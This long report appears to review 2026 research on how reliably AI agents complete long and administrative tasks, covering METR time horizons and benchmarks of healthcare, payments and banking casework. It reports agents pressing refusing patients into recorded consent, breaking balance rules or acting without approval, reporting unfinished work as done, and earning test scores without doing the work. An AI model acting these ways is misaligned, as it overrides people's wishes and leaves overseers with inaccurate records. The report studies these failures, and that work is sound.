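Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tested how success changes with the length of a task. They gave ten models 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, and ran each task three times in two different setups, for a total of 23,392 completed runs. The models were all open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them. In the basic setup, average success fell as the tasks got longer:

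| Time a person would need | Average pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 50.5% |
| 2 hours or more | 52.1% |

The decline depended on the kind of work. Counting partial progress, agents completed 90% of the work on the shortest software tasks but only 44% on the longest. In document processing, which is closest to administrative work, the figure fell only from 74% to 71%. The researchers explain that a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25. A person reads a long policy document slowly, but an agent can read it with one call, so a long case file does not necessarily require many steps.

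Khanal and colleagues conclude that agents' success falls faster than p^n predicts, but their figures give only mixed support for this. One of their two examples is Qwen3 30B, which solved 75.8% of the short tasks. If a long task were like four short ones in a row, the model should have solved 33% of the tasks of 30 minutes to two hours, but it solved only 22.2%. However, the same calculation for all ten models shows that eight did better than predicted on these tasks. DeepSeek V3, for example, solved 84.8%, compared with a prediction of about 74%. For tasks of 5 to 30 minutes, which the researchers treat as two short ones, six models did worse than predicted and four did better. The multipliers of four and two are also rough guesses.

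Some of the failures on long tasks had little to do with errors building up. For GLM-4.5 Air, the share of runs that ended before the agent completed the first part of the task rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest. The researchers take this as a sign that agents persist in their mistakes, but it may also mean that long tasks are harder to start. An office would want to know which explanation is right, since checks late in the procedure cannot help with a case that went wrong at intake.

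The researchers also tested whether keeping notes would help agents on long tasks. It helped none of the ten models and made six worse, because writing and rereading the notes used up steps and space in the prompt. A simple notepad therefore may not solve the problem of long case files. But the researchers did not test the leading proprietary models, which they expect to be more reliable. They also cut off any run that used too much text, which may have lowered scores on the longest tasks.

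### Measuring agents by the length of task

The best-known measure of what agents can do is also based on human time. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long a task an agent can complete with a given chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. For other tasks it relies on estimates.
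2. It runs the agent six times on each task.
3. It fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs.
4. It finds the task length at which the curve passes through 50%, which is the agent's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 80%.

The horizon describes the difficulty of the work, and the agent usually finishes several times faster than a person. The horizon also averages over very different results. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

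One way to interpret a horizon is to assume that an agent has the same risk of failing in every minute of a task. This assumption, which engineers call a constant hazard, gives the p^n model with minutes in place of steps. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is 2^(−t/h). The 80% horizon should then be about 32% of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about 1.4% of it.

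For GPT-5, a constant hazard predicts an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes, but *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that METR's figure was 25 minutes. GPT-5 therefore failed more often on fairly short tasks than predicted, which fits METR's finding that it fails some tasks every time.

The comparison is approximate. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people about 30 minutes are hardly any harder for AI than those that take about 2 minutes. GPT-5's 80% horizon lies in that range, so a small change in its success rate could move the horizon a long way.

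The latest agents handle much longer tasks. METR published its newest results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on the news site The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task leading models can manage doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The pace has picked up since January, when METR (2026) revised its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, or a little over four months.

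The trend in time horizons is better established than any single estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied METR's assumptions about human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), a METR researcher estimates Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours. The range is wide because METR then had few tasks long enough to test the model.

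Scoring becomes less reliable on long tasks too. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the successes on tasks longer than eight hours, because the agent had earned the score without doing the work properly. An office would face the same problem if it counted closed cases without checking how the agent closed them.

METR does not publish a 99% horizon, which would be closer to what an office needs. To measure one, it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. If an agent has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and its risk of failure stays constant throughout a task, its horizon would be 13 hours at 80% and only 35 minutes at 99%. GPT-5's results suggest that even this estimate may be too high.

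A long time horizon is also weak evidence of how well an agent will handle routine casework. METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. METR would count 1,000 one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. By the same logic, a queue of 1,000 benefit applications is a short task repeated many times, and the relevant measure is how many the agent gets wrong.

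Real work is often messier than these tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style estimates of time horizons with what OpenAI and Google found in their own research work. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because Naam inferred the METR-style horizons from a different index of AI capability, but they are large enough that an office can't safely assume a published horizon will hold for its own files.

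### Are agents becoming more reliable?

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University studied whether agents have become more reliable as they have become more capable. The researchers borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

The models attempted two sets of tasks, with five attempts at each task. One set, GAIA, has 165 tasks that require an agent to search the web, work with files and reason over several steps. The other, τ-bench, simulates customer service. The researchers used 26 airline tasks from it, in which the agent changes bookings and issues refunds.

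| Dimension | How the researchers tested it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency: does the agent do the same thing each time? | Repeated every task under the same conditions | Results varied between runs for all models, with little improvement over time |
| Robustness: does it cope with changed conditions? | Made tools fail, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Most models coped with failures and new formats, but many still stumbled over rewording |
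| Predictability: does it know when it is likely to be wrong? | Asked the agent to rate its confidence after each task | Confidence matched average success much better in recent models |
| Safety: does it break rules, and how badly? | Had a language model look for violations | Recent models broke far fewer rules, and serious violations were rare |

The researchers calculate consistency of outcomes from p̂, the share of runs in which an agent succeeds on a given task. For each task they compute (2p̂ − 1)², then average the results over all tasks. With five runs, a task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two.

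An agent that always fails would therefore get a perfect score, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy. Agent A from the earlier example would score 1. Agent B should score 0.04, but with only five runs per task, chance alone would raise its average to about 0.23. The measure can make an erratic agent look somewhat steadier than it is.

Accuracy rose substantially over the 24 months, but overall reliability rose only a little, improving moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It leaves out safety, one of the areas in which agents improved most. The researchers report safety separately so that good averages cannot hide rare disasters.

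An agent is well calibrated when its confidence matches its success rate, but good calibration doesn't always show which cases are wrong. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every case and gets 80% of them right is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence is the same for right and wrong cases. Recent models have become better at separating their successes from their failures on τ-bench but not on GAIA. This ability affects how far an office can rely on an agent's confidence to select cases for human review.

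Agents also tended to take the same kinds of actions on each run but in a different order, which makes it harder for an auditor to compare how they handled similar cases. The most common violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount. An agent that makes such mistakes in one case in ten may still be useful if a person approves each payment, but Rabanser and colleagues argue that it could be unacceptable if it acted alone.

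Smaller models were often as consistent as larger, more capable ones, or more so, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to solve a task and uses a different one each time. Models that reason at length before answering were generally more reliable than those that do not, though their accuracy improved more than their reliability.

The study covers only two sets of tasks, and the researchers tested each with a single design of agent software. Another design might have produced steadier results. They also used a language model, which can make mistakes, to judge whether the agents broke rules. The newest systems they tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, came out before GPT-6 Astra, so the results do not show whether the latest models have closed the gap.

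Faulty tests can distort such results too. The airline part of τ-bench originally had 50 tasks, but other researchers found errors in 24 of them, including wrong answers in the answer key. When Rabanser and colleagues kept only the 26 sound tasks, accuracy rose and nearly all the agents looked more predictable. Some of the agents' apparent overconfidence had come from correct answers that the test marked wrong.

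## How well agents complete administrative work in tests

Several research groups have built simulated offices to test whether an agent can finish a whole case. These offices contain invented records, working forms and written rules, and in some a language model plays the customer or patient. When the agent stops, the researchers compare what it did with the correct way to handle the case.

### Most steps right, most cases wrong

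In *HEALTHADMINBENCH*, Bedi, Welch and colleagues (2026) tested agents on the paperwork that passes between US hospitals and health insurers. Drawing on more than 100 hours of observing staff, they built four imitation systems: a patient-record system, two insurers' websites and a fax service. Agents operate these systems through the screen. The 135 tasks are 60 prior authorizations, 60 claims that an insurer has refused to pay, and 15 orders for medical equipment.

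In one task, the agent is asked to order a patient's feeding pump by faxing her documents to the supplier. Her insurer requires a doctor's evaluation from the previous six months, but the one on file is older. The agent should send nothing and leave a note saying that the doctor must provide a new evaluation. If it sends the fax, it fails the task, even if it filled in everything else correctly.

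The researchers divided the tasks into 1,698 subtasks, such as finding a diagnosis code or attaching the right document. An agent completes a task only if it passes every subtask. Among seven combinations of model and software, Claude Opus 4.6 completed the most tasks, while GPT-5.4 passed the most subtasks:

| | Subtasks passed | Tasks completed | Completed tasks predicted by p^n |
|---|---|---|---|
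| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.4% | 36.3% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.8% | 26.7% | 9% |

The prediction uses the average of about 12.6 subtasks per task. Both agents did much better than predicted, partly because their mistakes clustered in certain tasks and partly because tasks vary in length.

Claude made more mistakes than GPT-5.4, but in fewer tasks. An office that chose its agent by subtask score would therefore have picked GPT-5.4, even though it completed fewer tasks.

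Both agents passed about 96% of the subtasks that involved finding information, but only 66% to 71% of those that involved a final action, such as submitting a form or deciding what to do about a refused claim. Claude completed 11 of the 15 equipment orders and 38% of the prior authorizations, but only 25% of the refused claims, which more often require the agent to apply medical or coverage knowledge.

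### Long cases and a thick rulebook

Chen, Metelski and colleagues (2026), in *χ-Bench*, gave agents a handbook of 1,290 documents and cases that can involve conversations with doctors or patients. The 75 cases fall into equal groups:

- **Clinic requests:** the agent prepares a prior authorization request for a clinic and sends it to the insurer.
- **Insurer reviews:** the agent checks a request against the insurer's policy and issues a decision.
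- **Care management:** the agent acts as a nurse who phones a patient with a serious condition, offers a support programme and writes a care plan.

A person needs 21 steps on average to handle one of these cases. The agent cannot take back a step after submitting it or passing it on.

The researchers tested 30 combinations of model and software, with three attempts at each case. The best was Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code, Anthropic's software for coding agents. Its pass@1 was 28.0%, and it completed 18.7% of cases on all three attempts. Its consistency varied greatly with the kind of work:

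| | Pass@1 | Pass^3 |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer reviews | 41.3% | 40.0% |
| Clinic requests | 18.7% | 12.0% |
| Care management | 24.0% | 4.0% |

On insurer reviews, Claude succeeded on almost the same cases every time, while in care management it rarely repeated a success.

Agents had particular trouble with incomplete files. Averaged over all 30 combinations, they succeeded in 38% of attempts when the clinic's request was ready to submit and 1.6% when documents were missing. Incomplete files are routine in casework, as when Dana Reyes left wages off her form, so an agent's score on complete files is a poor guide to how it would handle a normal caseload.

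Seventeen of the 75 cases went unsolved in all 90 attempts by agents. These cases may be very hard, or the test's requirements may be too specific. One healthcare worker who had not helped build the test completed 13 of the 15 cases they attempted, including all five clinic requests. This suggests that most cases are manageable, although the sample is small.

#### A queue of cases in one session

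To imitate an office queue, Chen and colleagues also gave two agents all 25 cases of one kind to finish in a single session. Their average success rate was 3.8%, compared with about 23% when they handled the same cases separately. The agents opened many cases, saved partial work and finished few. In the sessions the researchers inspected, a median of 21 cases were open at once.

The limit on how much text a model can process at once does not explain the drop. Claude Opus 4.7 never had to condense its earlier material during the sessions of clinic requests, yet it finished about as few cases as GPT-5.5, which had to do so four to six times per session. An office can avoid much of this problem by starting a new session for each case.

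Neither agent submitted any of the clinic requests, but each passed an average of two cases per session. In five of the 25 cases, the patient's record lacks evidence that the insurer requires, and the clinic should get it from the doctor before submitting anything. An agent that submits nothing can pass such a case, which probably explains the result, but Chen and colleagues do not report which cases passed.

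If this explanation is right, the agents may have passed without recognising what was missing, because agents too overloaded to submit anything would have avoided a mistake they usually make. When agents handled these five cases one at a time, they passed in only 2.2% of attempts across all 30 combinations.

#### An agent on each side

In another experiment, GPT-5.5 acted for both the clinic and the insurer on 23 prior authorization cases. It passed none of them, compared with 30.4% when it acted only for the clinic.

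A case passed only if both agents met every requirement, so some patients may have received the right decision even though no case passed. But in 18 cases the insurer's agent never completed the doctor's decision, which in real life would leave the patient waiting. Five cases required a conversation between the clinic's doctor and the insurer's doctor, but none of these took place. Two such conversations occurred in cases that did not need one.

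### How agents fail

Chen and colleagues sorted 5,886 failed attempts by cause, using fixed rules and a language model:

| Cause | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong judgement | 35.4% | The agent finds the right evidence but applies the criterion incorrectly |
| Missing step | 23.3% | The agent assembles a request but never submits it |
| Getting stuck or giving up | 15.6% | The agent runs out of the 30 minutes allowed |
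| Misreading a rule | 13.2% | The agent gets the wording of a criterion wrong |
| Faulty tool call | 10.7% | One badly formed request ends the whole attempt |
| Crash outside the agent's control | 1.0% | The test software fails |
| Invention | 0.8% | The agent reports a finished care plan that the system never accepted |

Agents rarely invented facts or results, though the researchers counted inventions narrowly. The researchers flagged 136 attempts as possible inventions, then reclassified 88 of them as wrong judgements after a closer look. Wrong judgements are harder for a reviewer to notice than inventions, because the evidence in the file is real.

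An agent running on Grok 4.3 prepared a request for shoulder surgery, and the system flagged 16 required fields as empty. The agent already had all the information it needed to fill them in, but it stopped and recommended next steps instead.

Many agents also decided cases without reading the rules. On average, they opened only 29% of the handbook documents needed to handle a case correctly. The share was 18.5% in attempts that failed because the agent misread a rule and 44% in those that failed because it made a wrong judgement, so better search alone would not prevent errors of judgement.

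Bedi and colleagues found another weakness when they read through Claude's attempts at hospital paperwork. When the agents discovered on the insurer's website that they needed a detail from the patient's record, they rarely went back to look for it. They also lost details they had seen earlier but not written down, even though the researchers had given them a place for notes.

#### Patients pressed into consent

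In 337 of the failed attempts in χ-Bench, a patient refused to join a support programme and the agent kept pressing until the patient agreed. One simulated patient, Arun Desai, who had kidney failure and diabetes, said he was doing fine with his routine and that every programme added paperwork. GPT-5.4 kept changing the offer and asking again until he gave in, then recorded that he had consented.

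The handbook requires the agent to treat a clear refusal as final once it has briefly clarified the facts. Desai's record would still look correct to anyone who checked only whether he had consented. A reviewer would have to read the conversation to find out how the agent got his agreement.

The scoring may have made this problem worse. In 15 of the 25 care management cases, the patient refuses at first. The agent passes only if the patient eventually agrees freely, so an agent that accepts the refusal and closes the case fails. Some of the low scores in care management may therefore come from agents that respected the patient's wishes. A real programme that judged its agents by how many patients they enrolled would create the same incentive to pressure patients.

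### The right result by a forbidden route

An agent can reach the right outcome and still break a rule on the way. *BizAgentBench* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with 50 tasks based on procedures at a large payments company. The agent has to find the relevant rules among 789 documents, some out of date, and the tools it needs among 601. A simulated customer answers questions and approves transactions.

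Zhao and colleagues count a task as a strict success only if the agent reaches the goal, follows the rules throughout and causes no forbidden side effects. In one task, a customer has $60 in an account and must keep at least $20 there at all times. An accountant is owed $60 immediately and $40 soon afterwards. One agent handled it like this:

| Event | Change | Balance |
|---|---|---|
| Opening balance | | $60.00 |
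| The agent pays the first $60 | −$60.00 | $0.00 |
| A refund arrives | +$18.66 | $18.66 |
| The agent posts a correction to the account | +$50.00 | $68.66 |
| The agent pays the remaining $40 | −$40.00 | $28.66 |

The accountant receives both payments, and the account ends above the minimum balance. But the balance falls to zero after the first payment and is still below the minimum after the refund. Checking only the final balance would miss the breach.

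The results for four of the ten models show how often this matters:

| Model | Reached the goal | Strict success | Strict success on all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.0% | 64.0% | Run only once |
| GPT-6 Sol | 64.7% | 61.3% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 46.7% | 43.3% | 26.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42.0% | 32.7% | 10.0% |

The two best models usually failed because they did not reach the goal, and seldom because they broke a rule to reach it. Qwen, by contrast, broke a rule in 14 of the 63 runs in which it reached the goal.

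Strict success counts serious and harmless violations alike as failures. In eight of Qwen's 14 runs, the agent tried to carry out a transaction before the customer had approved it. The system refused and no money moved, but these runs still counted as failures. By contrast, no system stopped the payment that emptied the $60 account.

Many tasks are hard because an early choice uses up something the agent will need later. In one, the agent must pay two suppliers in full and spend no more than $75 on bank charges. It can use a service that guarantees the full amount arrives, but only once. If it uses this service for the smaller invoice, both suppliers still end up with the right amount, but the charges come to $80.

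#### Checking what the agent did, not what it wrote

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) applied a similar strict standard to 555 customer service tasks in areas such as retail, travel, payments and IT support. In one task, the agent processed the same $15.50 order twice. Its reply was correct, and it had taken the required actions in the right order. The mistake showed only in the customer's loyalty balance, which was 310 instead of 155.

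For the four systems the researchers examined this way, grading only the replies would have raised the success rate by about 11 percentage points. An office that judged an agent only by its letters to applicants would overrate it for the same reason.

In 165 of the tasks, the researchers specified something the agent must not do. Agents obeyed these prohibitions in 91.2% of attempts but completed the whole task in only 66.8%. Most failures came from leaving permitted work unfinished or doing it wrongly. A low violation count is therefore weak evidence that an agent works well, since an agent that does nothing would also commit few violations.

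The 16 systems had success rates from 64.3% to 83.6%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest. Over three rounds, it averaged 85.5% and completed 78.2% of the tasks in all three. These scores are higher than those in BizAgentBench partly because the tasks are shorter. Agents made an average of two to eight tool calls per task, while the reference solutions in BizAgentBench average 112 calls.

Higher cost did not lead to better results. Claude Opus 5 came second in the first round and cost an estimated $191 for the full set of tasks, while Gemini cost $16.

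### Getting the facts before acting

Agents often fail because they act before they know enough. Zhao and colleagues measured this by giving DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash some of the information in advance:

| What the agent received at the start | Strict success |
|---|---|
| The customer's opening request only | 43.3% |
| The request and the documents that apply | 50.0% |
| The request and everything the customer knows | 70.0% |

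Agents improved much more when they knew the customer's circumstances than when they had the right documents. Part of that gain may come from avoiding misunderstandings, because the researchers also removed the simulated customer when they supplied the circumstances. The result suggests that an office could improve an agent's work more with a form that asks the right questions than with a better search tool. In Reyes's case, the form could have asked who else lived at the address.

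*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents find and use information in a simulated bank. Its test, τ-Banking, has 97 tasks and 698 documents, and a typical task requires information from about 19 documents. At launch, the best agent completed 25.5% of tasks on a single attempt. Even when the researchers gave agents exactly the documents each task required, the best score was only 39.7%.

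The remaining failures were in how agents used the information. In one task, a customer wants to dispute a charge and raise her credit limit. The bank automatically rejects an increase while a dispute is open, but many agents followed the order of her request and filed the dispute first. In another, a customer says that the bank has approved all his disputes and asks for the money. The agent has already seen that one dispute is still under review, yet many agents credited the account without checking again.

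### How quickly scores are rising

τ-Banking has been in use long enough to show a trend. Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, a report by the company that developed the test, gives the launch figure from March 2026 and a later result for GPT-5.5. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* provides more recent scores from its own runs:

| Best result | Tasks completed on a single attempt |
|---|---|
| March 2026: GPT-5.2 | 25.5% |
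| Later in 2026: GPT-5.5 | 37.4% |
| Latest: Qwen3.8 Max | 51.3% |

The best score has doubled within the year, though the testers may have used different settings. Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3 are less than one point behind Qwen. Consistency has improved too. Sierra reports that the share of tasks the leading agent completed on all four attempts rose from 9.3% to 20.6% between the first two results.

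GPT-5.5 also needed only about nine searches per task, compared with 19 for GPT-5.2. Sierra found that the strongest agents searched again whenever the customer mentioned something new, while the weakest searched once at the start and relied on those results.

*SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025), an older test, had agents follow written procedures in ten industries, including registering patients and checking business customers for a bank. Across more than 1,800 tasks, one agent design succeeded 27% of the time on average and another 48%. When the agents had many more tools than they needed, they chose a wrong one almost every time. In BizAgentBench, GPT-6 Sol had 601 tools to search through and still achieved strict success in more than 60% of runs, though the tasks differ, so the comparison is only rough.

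Most of the low scores in health care come from older models. The newest models tested were GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in Bedi and colleagues' study, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in Chen and colleagues' study. Even BizAgentBench and CRM-Agent-Bench, both published in October 2026, do not include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November. Current agents may do considerably better than the ones tested.

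### How far to trust the tests

A score belongs to a model and the software around it, and changing the software can matter more than changing the model. Claude Opus 4.6 completed very different shares of the hospital tasks in HealthAdminBench under different arrangements:

| Software | What the model receives | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers' | Pictures of the screen | 14.8% |
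| Anthropic's | Pictures of the screen | 36.3% |
| The researchers' | A structured list of everything on the page | 51.9% |

Real insurers' websites rarely provide such a clean list, so 51.9% is probably too optimistic for most hospitals. The results in the first two rows also differ widely, even though the model and the kind of input were the same, so an office that buys an agent should test the complete product.

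Training on similar work also greatly improves performance. Bedi and colleagues trained Qwen 3.5, an open-weight model, on worked solutions to 100 of their tasks and tested it on the other 35. It completed 40% of them, 23 percentage points more than before training. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the models without this training, completed about 26%.

The gain is only eight tasks, and the trained model was tested on the same imitation websites it had practised on. It might lose much of its advantage when an insurer redesigns its site or changes its policy. Still, the result suggests that agents fail partly because they are unfamiliar with the work. Showing them a few examples may not be enough, since Chen and colleagues found no consistent improvement when they gave agents one or three worked cases to read.

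#### Judges and simulated people

Some scores depend on grading by a language model. In χ-Bench, the judge was Claude Opus 4.7, and the highest-scoring agent also ran on a Claude model. When the researchers used GLM-5.2 as the judge instead, that agent's score fell from 28.0% to 21.8%, less than a point above GPT-5.5, which stayed at 20.9%. A healthcare worker who reviewed nine of the Claude agent's attempts agreed with the original judge on eight, but nine attempts are too few to show which judge is more accurate.

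HealthAdminBench has a similar weakness because GPT-5.4 graded 521 of the subtasks, including some of its own work. Its grades matched those of human reviewers 93% of the time, but the researchers checked only its grading of Claude's work. BizAgentBench avoids this problem by using ordinary code to check whether each task succeeded.

Simulated customers cause few scoring errors. Shi and colleagues had two people review 194 conversations, and the reviewers found four in which the simulated customer made a mistake that could have prevented success. When Zhao and colleagues used other models to simulate the customer, Qwen's success rate changed by at most 3.3 percentage points.

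Simulated customers are still easier to deal with than many real ones. Shi and colleagues note that theirs do not reproduce unclear language, poor grammar or differences in what people know. An applicant writing in a second language would be a harder test.

#### What the tests leave out

Few of the studies show how well people would do under the same rules. In χ-Bench, a healthcare worker completed 13 of 15 cases and did far better than any agent, but both failures came from interpreting policy. SNAP's payment errors show on a much larger scale that people also make mistakes. Without a proper human baseline, an office cannot tell whether an agent that completes 60% of cases is much worse than its staff or is being held to a standard that few of them would meet.

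Small samples also limit the comparisons. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Sol are less than three percentage points apart on BizAgentBench, where each task is worth two points and Claude attempted each task only once. Repeating the test could easily change the ranking.

Many of the researchers work for companies with an interest in the results. Sierra, which produced τ-Banking, and Salesforce, which produced CRM-Agent-Bench, both sell agents. Ant International, a payments company, employs most of the BizAgentBench team. A company may benefit from a test that makes its approach look necessary, even if the scores are low. The researchers have published many of their tasks and programs, so outsiders can check much of this work. Artificial Analysis has already run τ-Banking independently.

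The simulated offices also leave out everyday obstacles. Bedi and colleagues removed security codes, automatic logouts and the puzzles that websites use to block software, and they kept the websites and policies the same throughout the test. An agent in a real hospital would face these obstacles, and a failed login halfway through a request could stop a case that it completed in the test.

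## How agents apply rules and how software can enforce them

As the tests in a simulated bank showed, an agent can have all the right documents and still get a case wrong. Applying a rule takes several steps, such as those for the SNAP rule that puts Dana Reyes's son, who is under 22, in her household:

| What the agent must do | In the Reyes case | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Find the rule | Search the manual for rules on household members | It searches for the wrong term or decides without searching |
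| Establish that the rule is current and covers the case | Check the manual's date and whether the state has its own policy on lodgers | It uses a page that the agency has since replaced |
| Read the conditions | Note that the son counts even if he buys his own food | It overlooks "even if" and treats him as a separate household |
| Match the facts to the conditions | Find out the son's age and where he lives | It accepts "household of one" from the form |
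| Act in the required order | Ask for proof and wait for the interview before deciding | It enters the denial first |

*MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents using six small or low-cost models on 285 tasks based on written manuals, such as an airline's customer service policy and a cabin safety handbook, and recorded 10,895 failed checks. The agent left out a tool call that the manual required in 76% of these, made a forbidden call in 20%, and made the right calls in the wrong order in only 2%. The last figure is low partly because the researchers counted a skipped first step as missing, not as out of order.

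Most of the skipped calls were lookups. In one task, a customer wanted to swap an item in an order that could no longer be changed. One model looked up the customer, the order and both items, found the problem and changed nothing. Two others had the rule, but on all five attempts they read the order and changed it immediately, without checking the facts the rule depends on.

### Finding a rule is not following it

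Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested whether agents follow a policy they have read. In their scenario, a business customer complains about a service outage and wants a refund. Company policy requires the agent to confirm what the customer is entitled to, open a ticket and offer a 30-day extension. If the customer declines, the agent must offer a 50% service credit. The agent may refund up to $500 only after the customer has declined both offers.

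The researchers ran six models five times each with three interfaces. In this part of the test, the customer turns down the extension and asks for the money, so the agent should offer the credit:

| Interface | Runs that retrieved the policy | Runs that recorded the credit offer | Runs with everything right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent that sees every tool | 30 of 30 | 20 | 20 |
| A coordinator that passes work to specialist agents | 30 of 30 | 14 | 9 |
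| One agent that loads the tools for one role at a time | 30 of 30 | 20 | 19 |

The agents retrieved the policy in every run, but in a third to just over half of the runs they did not record the required offer. An office that checked only whether its agent had opened the right document would have missed these failures.

In an earlier part of the test, agents often described the extension in their reply without calling the tool that records it. The customer would have received a proper offer, but the company's records would not have shown it. That matters when a later step depends on whether the customer has already received an offer.

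The model made a large difference. With every tool visible, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 passed all five runs, while Claude Haiku 4.5 passed none. The researchers work for Skilder, which sells the role-based interface, and they simulated all the tools. Their product did no better in this test than a plain list of tools, so commercial interest is unlikely to explain the main finding.

### Three ways to build rules into an agent

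An office can give the agent its rules as text, have a checker guide it through the procedure, or let ordinary code run the procedure. The designs differ most in who chooses the next step:

| | Rules as text | PolicyGuide | STAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Staff put the policy in the agent's instructions or a searchable manual | A language model turns the policy into a graph of steps, and people check it | A language model turns the policy into a graph of small tasks, and people review it |
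| Who chooses the next step | The agent | The agent, on a checker's advice | Ordinary code |
| What the agent sees of the policy | All of it, or whatever it finds | All of it, plus an instruction for the next step | Only the part that its current task needs |
| What happens if it tries to skip a step | Nothing stops it | The checker names the missing step, and the software blocks the first early change to a record | The code does not move the case forward |

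#### A checker that follows the case

Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUIDE*, describe a checker that works alongside the agent:

1. Before the agent handles any cases, a language model turns the policy into a graph. Each point on the graph is a step, such as confirming the customer's identity, with a condition that shows when the step is complete.
2. Whenever the customer sends a message, a second model reads the conversation and picks up the case at its saved position on the graph.
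3. This checker moves past every completed step. A fact counts only if a tool result confirms it, while a customer's choices and consent count from the messages.
4. At the first unfinished step, it tells the agent what to do next.
5. If the agent tries to change a record too early, the software removes the tool call and runs the checker again.

The last step can block a call only once per customer message. If the agent ignores the advice and repeats the call, the call goes through, so PolicyGuide does not fully control the agent.

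Kang and colleagues tested it with GPT-5.4 on τ²-bench, the successor to the τ-bench customer service test. They also went through each policy by hand to count how many of its requirements make one action wait for the outcome of another:

| | Requirements that impose an order | Pass^4 with rules as text | Pass^4 with PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 4.7% | 46% | 62% |
| Retail | 3.6% | 60% | 61% |
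| Telecom | 54% | 19% | 61% |

The checker made the biggest difference in telecom, where the agent must diagnose a fault, tell the customer how to fix it and test whether the fix worked, in that order. It made almost no difference in retail, where most rules are conditions that the agent can check in any order before it acts. Benefits casework has both kinds of rule, but deadlines, requests for proof and interviews make it more like telecom.

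The researchers then tried each part of the design separately, on 40 tasks per field:

| Pass^4 | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with the written policy | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Agent with the graph in its instructions | 35.0% | 32.5% |
| Checker that works from the written policy | 57.5% | 35.0% |
| Checker that works from the graph | 72.5% | 67.5% |

Giving the agent the graph as text helped a little in telecom but made results worse in retail. A clearer manual therefore cannot replace software that tracks a case's progress.

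PolicyGuide also improved compliance. In telecom, the share of runs that reached the right result and followed every required step rose from 17.5% to 56.2%, though nearly half still got the result wrong or broke procedure. The checker adds $0.34 to $0.56 per task and makes tasks take more than five times as long. A retail conversation went from about 35 seconds to more than three minutes.

#### Code that runs the procedure

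Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *STAGE*, go further. They work for the Canadian bank BMO, which is trying the system in an internal pilot. STAGE handles a case like this:

1. The software gives the model one small task, with the relevant part of the policy, the tools for that task and the facts that earlier tasks established.
2. The model returns its findings and evidence in a fixed format.
3. The software checks the format and asks again if something is missing.
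4. It saves the findings, follows the graph to the next task and starts again.

In a benefits office, the model might read a payslip and report the monthly income, but it could not decide to leave out the interview. The researchers compared STAGE with a single agent that had the complete policy and ran on the same model. STAGE raised pass^3 in all 18 comparisons, by between 7.5 and 66 percentage points. One set of 50 cases covers customers who dispute card payments:

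| Model | Pass^3, single agent | Pass^3, STAGE | Cost per case, single agent | Cost per case, STAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54% | 96% | $0.007 | $0.027 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24% | 90% | $0.036 | $0.209 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 24% | 70% | $0.070 | $0.056 |

Across all the tests, STAGE cost between 0.77 and 14 times as much as the single agent. Even the most expensive combination cost less than 40 cents a case, much less than a few minutes of a caseworker's time would cost.

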